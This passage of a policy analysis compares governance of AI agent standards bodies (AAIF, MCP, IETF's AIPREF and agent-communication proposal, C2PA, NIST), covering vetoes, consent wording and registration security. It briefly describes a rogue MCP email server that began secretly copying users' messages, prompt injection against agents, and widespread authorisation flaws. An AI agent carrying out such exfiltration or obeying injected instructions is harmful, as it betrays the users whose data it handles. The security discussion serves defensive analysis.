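The Linux Foundation doesn't require this arrangement. Bucknall and colleagues compared AAIF with two other Linux Foundation funds. The PyTorch Foundation gives associate members a seat on its board. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which houses Kubernetes, gives silver members up to three seats and has a separate board for companies that use its software but don't sell it. Neither limits the number of platinum members. CNCF's charter also lists neutrality as a value and rejects "pay-to-play" decisions, whereas AAIF's charter has no values section or conflict-of-interest policy.

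Changing any of this will be particularly difficult in the foundation's first three years, when a platinum member that has contributed a project can veto charter amendments, new rules, an increase in the platinum limit and the admission of new projects. Bucknall and colleagues identify Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the companies with this power. Until about the end of 2028, any one of the three could stop a digital rights group from getting a board seat, even if all the other members wanted it to have one. Bucknall and colleagues don't claim that any company has abused the power.

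An advocate who lost an argument within MCP and took it to the foundation would meet some of the same people there. One of MCP's two leads chairs the foundation's technical committee, and a core maintainer co-chairs it. Nick Cooper of OpenAI is a core maintainer and sits on both the committee and AAIF's board.

Outsiders can see much more of this work than of JTC 21's. Nalley (2026) says in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that the technical committee records its fortnightly meetings and lets anyone observe them. Nalley chairs the governing board, so the article is partly promotional, but readers can easily check whether the recordings exist. AAIF's working groups are also open to members of every tier. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Working Groups* lists seven, and no chair comes from a platinum member, though two co-chairs do.

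Two of the seven groups could do something like a values review. One covers security and privacy. The other, chaired by people from IBM and JP Morgan Chase, tries to align AI agents with "legal, ethical, and regulatory expectations", including the EU AI Act. Both send proposals to the board and the technical committee. AAIF doesn't require MCP's maintainers to show either group a draft, and MCP's governance text doesn't provide for the kind of outside review that WebMCP's designers requested from W3C.

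### Random selection and recall at the IETF

Bucknall and colleagues contrast AAIF with the IETF, where ten randomly drawn contributors form a Nominating Committee that appoints most of the leaders. Someone can qualify for the draw by attending three of the last five meetings, for example. The ten contributors serve for one year, and most of the leaders they appoint serve for two.

A random draw gives small groups a chance of a say in appointments that they would rarely get through an election or a membership fee. If 9% of the people in the pool came from civil society, a committee of ten would have about a 61% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.91¹⁰). That member would still need to persuade the others, and real pools may contain fewer such people because qualifying takes time and often money. In AAIF, associate members have no say in appointments.

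The IETF also has a way to remove leaders. Twenty people who qualify for the Nominating Committee can petition to recall someone it appointed, such as an area director who keeps approving drafts with empty security sections. The IETF then selects a second committee at random, and three-quarters of that committee must agree to the removal. Neither AAIF nor MCP gives its wider community a similar procedure.

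These mechanisms make the IETF's leaders accountable to other engineers, not to the billions of people who use the internet. Bucknall and colleagues accept this and don't think AAIF should copy the IETF. They want AAIF's members to treat it as one demonstration that a standards body can share power and still function. Random selection mainly limits how long one group can keep control, and a committee of engineers chosen this way might care less about human rights than a company worried about its reputation.

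### What MCP requires and what it leaves to others

Under the November version of Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), an AI application "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", such as a function that sends an email or deletes a file. It must also get consent before sharing the user's data with a server, and users must understand what they are agreeing to.

Like most IETF standards, the MCP specification follows a convention in which words such as MUST and SHOULD state formal requirements only when they are in capitals. None of the sentences about consent uses capitals, so the "must" in them is not a formal requirement. The specification then states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and lists things that developers SHOULD do, such as building good consent screens. An application could therefore let an agent delete files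 without asking and still meet every formal requirement in that section. Bucknall and colleagues found the same wording about users' consent in the July 2026 version.

The maintainers do use capitals for technical security. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records several new requirements from July. For instance, an application MUST NOT use credentials from one authorisation server (the service that checks who may have access) with another. A tester can check this by watching the messages. The messages don't show whether a user understood a consent screen, which is a fair reason not to make understanding a formal requirement. But a tester could check whether an application asks before using a tool by running it, so the maintainers could have put that sentence in capitals.

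It is uncertain how much capitalized requirements would help. Browser makers ignored the IETF's privacy default for cookies even though it was a requirement. Frequent consent requests may also tire users. If an agent uses 60 tools while planning a trip, a user who has to approve each one will probably stop reading the requests after the first few. A better rule might require consent only for actions that are hard to undo, such as paying for a flight, but someone would have to define those actions.

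The same division of labour appears elsewhere in MCP. Its official catalogue of servers relies on the community to report bad ones and has postponed scanning their code. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial email server that behaved normally for 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' messages to an outsider. A user who had agreed to the first version would have had little reason to check later ones.

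In April 2026 the company OX Security reported a weakness in how MCP's official software starts programs on a user's own computer. Anthropic replied that this was not a flaw in the protocol, because MCP is designed on the assumption that whoever sets up the software is trustworthy. It said application developers should add the safeguards. The project updated its security policy to state this position clearly. One proposed fix would have stopped existing local servers from starting until their developers adapted them. The Internet Architecture Board made a similar argument about building blocks in its letter to the UN, but the argument is harder to accept here because many MCP developers build on the official software and inherit its behavior.

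Protocols cannot address some dangers. Prompt injection, for example, works on an agent much as a fraudulent email works on a person. Better or worse models could reduce or increase this risk without a change to MCP. Bucknall and colleagues note that models change every few months, so protocol designers can't predict this risk as well as the designers of email could predict human gullibility.

### A weaker option that stayed for compatibility

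Suppose someone wants a travel assistant to read their work calendar. Before the calendar's authorisation server asks the user to log in and approve, it must identify the application making the request. In March 2025 MCP adopted Dynamic Client Registration, in which the application registers automatically and the server issues it an identifier.

This put a lot of work on people who ran servers, many of whom lacked the expertise to do it safely. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues that tested real MCP servers with authorisation and found a flaw related to this method in 96.6% of them. The figure reflects how developers had implemented the method, which may still be safe when experts implement it, but a standard for a mass market needs to work for ordinary developers too.

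*Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, 2025) proposed an alternative that July. The application uses a web address as its identifier, such as https://example.com/client.json, and the authorisation server reads a description of the application from that page, so no sign-up is needed. MCP adopted this method in its November 2025 version but kept the old one as a fallback because many existing servers supported nothing else.

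The maintainers deprecated the old method in July 2026, which means that new software should not use it. A policy they adopted at the same time keeps deprecated features for at least 12 months, so the method can't be removed before July 2027, two years after Carleton and Parecki's proposal. The Model Context Protocol guidance on registration still lists it third of four options, ahead of asking the user to type in the details. An application that supports all four will therefore use the weaker method whenever a server offers nothing better, just as browsers fell back to unencrypted HTTP for years.

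The maintainers had a reasonable case for the fallback. Without it, thousands of connections might have stopped working at once, and some developers would have stayed on the old version of MCP to avoid that. But MCP was only a year old when its maintainers first faced this choice, and dropping a weak feature will be harder when more software depends on it.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest borrowing three measures that helped HTTPS spread. Someone could offer free automatic security checks for MCP servers. The official software could warn users by default when an agent connects to an unchecked server. Large companies and government agencies could refuse to use unchecked servers for important work. All three measures depend on the maintainers first defining what a safe server is, which they haven't yet done for several of the problems.

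### Whether concentrated control makes fixes faster

The registration case also gives some support to MCP's hierarchy. Carleton and Parecki made their proposal on 7 July 2025, and it was in the specification by 25 November, less than five months later. Parecki and Smith (2026) were still revising the IETF's own specification of the same method, *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*, a year after that. Two leads who care about safety can push a fix through while a larger body is still discussing it. Bucknall and colleagues raise this possibility and concede that concentrated power might be necessary to keep MCP secure.

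The comparison is somewhat unfair to the IETF, which has to specify the method for every kind of application, while MCP's maintainers only had to decide to use it. Parecki worked on both, so MCP also benefited from expertise that the IETF, a slower and more open body, had helped to develop. Small groups also miss deadlines, and MCP's maintainers have moved their next release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap.

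Speed can also introduce problems. Akamai credited the July 2026 release with removing several long-standing risks but warned that the new features create others. Akamai sells security services, so it has an interest in finding risks, but a large redesign would probably remove some risks and add new ones.

A more serious difficulty is that leads who can hurry a safety measure through can also block one that would cost their employers money, and nobody could overrule them. Political scientists distinguish between input legitimacy, which a body gets from listening to the people it affects, and output legitimacy, which it gets from serving them well. Defenders of MCP's hierarchy are in effect claiming output legitimacy. A single successful fix that threatened nobody's business is weak evidence for that claim. A better test would take all the safety proposals made to MCP and compare those that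 would have cost the leads' employers money with the rest, looking at how many of each succeeded and how long they took. The public record of proposals should make this possible.

### AIPREF and the meaning of "AI"

The IETF's AI Preferences (AIPREF) working group is developing a way for website owners to tell AI companies how they may use their content. A newspaper, for example, might want its articles to appear in search results but not be used to train models. The group began in January 2025 and had until the end of August to send its specifications to the IESG. In September it held a last call among its own members, the step before an IETF-wide one. In *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (IETF, 2025), the group admitted that the response was not what it had expected.

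Several participants objected that AI is "a technique, not a purpose". On this view, a publisher who forbids any use of AI on an article is a little like one who forbids processing it with the programming language Python. Search engines use AI at many stages, including some that readers never see. AI also translates articles and describes photographs to blind people. A ban would cover all of these uses, though most publishers who wanted one were probably thinking about chatbots.

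The group met in Zürich and redrafted its vocabulary around uses:

- **Foundation model production** means training or fine-tuning a general-purpose model on the content.
- **AI output** means putting the content into an AI system that generates something for its users.
- **Search** is a kind of AI output that links to the source and quotes it word for word, without summaries.

The newspaper could now refuse training and AI output but allow search. A search engine could then show a sentence from an article with a link to the page, but couldn't summarize the article. The new terms don't fully solve the problem the objectors raised. On a plain reading, an AI translation is an output that an AI system generates for a user, so the newspaper's refusal might still apply to a Thai translation that a reader requests. In October 2025 the group acknowledged that the new draft had problems and did not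 have consensus.

A September 2025 entry in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref) Group history* moves the deadlines for both of the group's documents back a year, to August 2026. In July 2026 the group was still active and still had both documents to deliver.

People's rights are at stake on both sides of this dispute. Writers want some control over their work, and readers benefit from translation and search. But the objectors argued mostly about whether the vocabulary made technical sense, and this was enough to send a nearly finished draft back for rewriting. The group had no good answer to the objection and so couldn't proceed, as Resnick's account of rough consensus requires. The delay also left publishers without an agreed way to object for another year, while AI companies could go on collecting content.

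AIPREF resembles Do Not Track, W3C's failed signal for refusing online tracking. Participants in both groups struggled to define what people could refuse, and both signals depend on companies that may lose money by obeying them. IETF's charter for the group, *AI Preferences (aipref)*, rules out work on technical enforcement and on auditing how companies train their models, so the standard will give publishers no way to tell whether a company complied. The narrow charter may help the group finish. A legislature or court could later give the signal legal force, which Do Not Track never had in most places, but the group can't count on that.

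### The proposal for an agent communication group

On 23 July 2026 the IETF held a two-hour session in Vienna on whether to form a working group for communication between AI agents. Engineers from Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Cisco and Alibaba presented the case, using the example of an agent that books a business trip through several other agents. If the traveller asks to cancel the hotel but keep the flight, that instruction has to reach the right agents, perhaps in different companies, while other tasks continue. The proposed protocol would keep track of the whole interaction.

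The participants liked the idea of a group much better than they liked its plan. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), a draft that one of the chairs compiled with the help of an AI agent, gives these results from a show of hands:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
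| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Form a working group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

About three-quarters of those who took a side on forming a group with this charter supported it, but a similar share of those who took a side on its scope thought the scope was wrong. Many people evidently hoped to form the group and fix the text. Laurent Ciavaglia, one of the proponents, suggested that some had read "correct" as "complete". The last two rows may matter more in the long run. Over three times as many people offered to write or review drafts as offered to implement the result, which is discouraging for a standard that companies are free to ignore.

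Much of the debate was about what the group should leave out. Ted Hardie wanted it to focus on passing context between agents that don't necessarily trust one another. Brian Trammell asked for the smallest useful set of new functions. Stephen Farrell, who co-wrote the IETF's policy on mass surveillance, worried that agents would have to pass on very complicated information about what each was allowed to do, and that nobody had shown how to do this safely. He suggested waiting until somebody had. Cullen Jennings of Cisco agreed that some uses might be impossible to secure today, but saw the IETF's rigour on privacy and security as a reason to do the work there.

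Someone also had to explain why MCP's users would want the new protocol. One participant pointed out that the next version of MCP would remove sessions, its own way of tracking a connection, and the maintainers published that version five days later. An MCP representative had proposed a change to the IETF charter, so the two communities were at least in contact.

The draft charter put the "behavioral security" of AI agents out of scope. Altanai Bisht objected to excluding the subject altogether because the protocol could carry signals that help applications detect fake calls or synthetic media. Naveed Ihsanullah raised a question about accountability. The charter cited auditing as one of its justifications, but a record of what an agent did is of little use to an injured person who can't find out who was responsible. The charter left identity to other IETF groups, and Ihsanullah pointed out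 that those groups deal with temporary credentials, not lasting ownership.

These are the kinds of questions a human rights reviewer would ask, but nobody presented them that way. The minutes mention privacy twice but never mention human rights, although the UN human rights office had spoken to HRPC at the same IETF meeting three days earlier. The session took place before the group existed, which is about as early as a review could come. A short list of rights questions could have gone to the people about to rewrite the charter. The IETF planned to continue the discussion on a new mailing list and invited anyone to propose changes to the text.

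### A harms assessment with a human rights group in charge

Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in 2021 to write a standard for attaching signed records to photographs, videos and other media. A record can show which device or program made a file and how it was edited. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people use video as evidence, led the coalition's task force on threats and harms, and C2PA published a harms assessment alongside its specification. Neither the MCP project nor the IETF has tried this approach.

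The assessment deals with harms that can occur when the standard works as intended. If someone films police beating a protester, a signed record of the time, place and device could persuade a court that the video is genuine, but it could also lead the police to the person who filmed it. If that person removes the record, viewers may assume that the video is fake. People whose phones are too old to create one face the same suspicion. An ordinary security review would look for ways to forge a record and could easily miss these harms.

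C2PA's standard does not require people to put their names in the record. This fits the concerns of WITNESS, but camera makers and software companies also had reasons to avoid collecting names, so it is hard to tell how much the task force changed. The task force's members could not block the specification, because a steering committee made up mostly of companies makes the final decisions. But the arrangement put a rights organisation inside the drafting process from an early stage, which HRPC never managed with QUIC. Suspicion of unsigned media remains a largely unsolved problem, because it depends on how news organisations, social media companies and viewers treat a missing record.

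### NIST's initiative on AI agents

The US standards agency NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the initiative aims to promote trusted adoption of AI agents and cement "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". It has supported a paper on how software agents should identify themselves and get permission to act, and a request for public comments on agent security. It also works with the companies behind industry protocols instead of trying to replace those protocols.

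NIST can help a values review in ways that AAIF's associate members can't. As a public agency, it can ask everyone for comments, and the US government could later require companies to follow NIST's advice if they want to sell agents to federal departments, as it once required HTTPS on federal websites. But the initiative's stated aims concern trade and security. A warning that permanent identifiers for agents would also make their owners easy to track would be relevant to security, but it would be harder to show that a warning that agents might treat disabled people unfairly fell within those aims.

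### The reviews compared

The table compares the six venues on the four features of a values review.

| Venue | Who asks | When | Must authors answer? | Can a bad answer stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Anyone who comments on a proposal | Before the core maintainers vote | No formal duty | Yes, if the maintainers or a lead choose to stop it |
| AAIF | Members of its working groups | No fixed stage | No | No; the board and technical committee decide |
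| AIPREF | Any participant | Throughout drafting | Yes, under rough consensus | Yes; objections sent the 2025 draft back |
| Agent communication proposal | Any participant | Before the group exists | Yes, under rough consensus | It can delay or reshape the charter |
| C2PA | A task force led by a human rights group | During drafting | No binding duty | No; the steering committee decides |
| NIST's initiative | The agency and public commenters | Before there is a standard | No | No |

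Of the six, C2PA asked the most thorough questions about harm to people and AIPREF gave objectors the most power to stop a draft, but none combines such questions with that power. AIPREF's participants could do so under existing IETF rules, because anyone who brings a well-argued concern about readers' or writers' rights to the mailing list is entitled to an answer.
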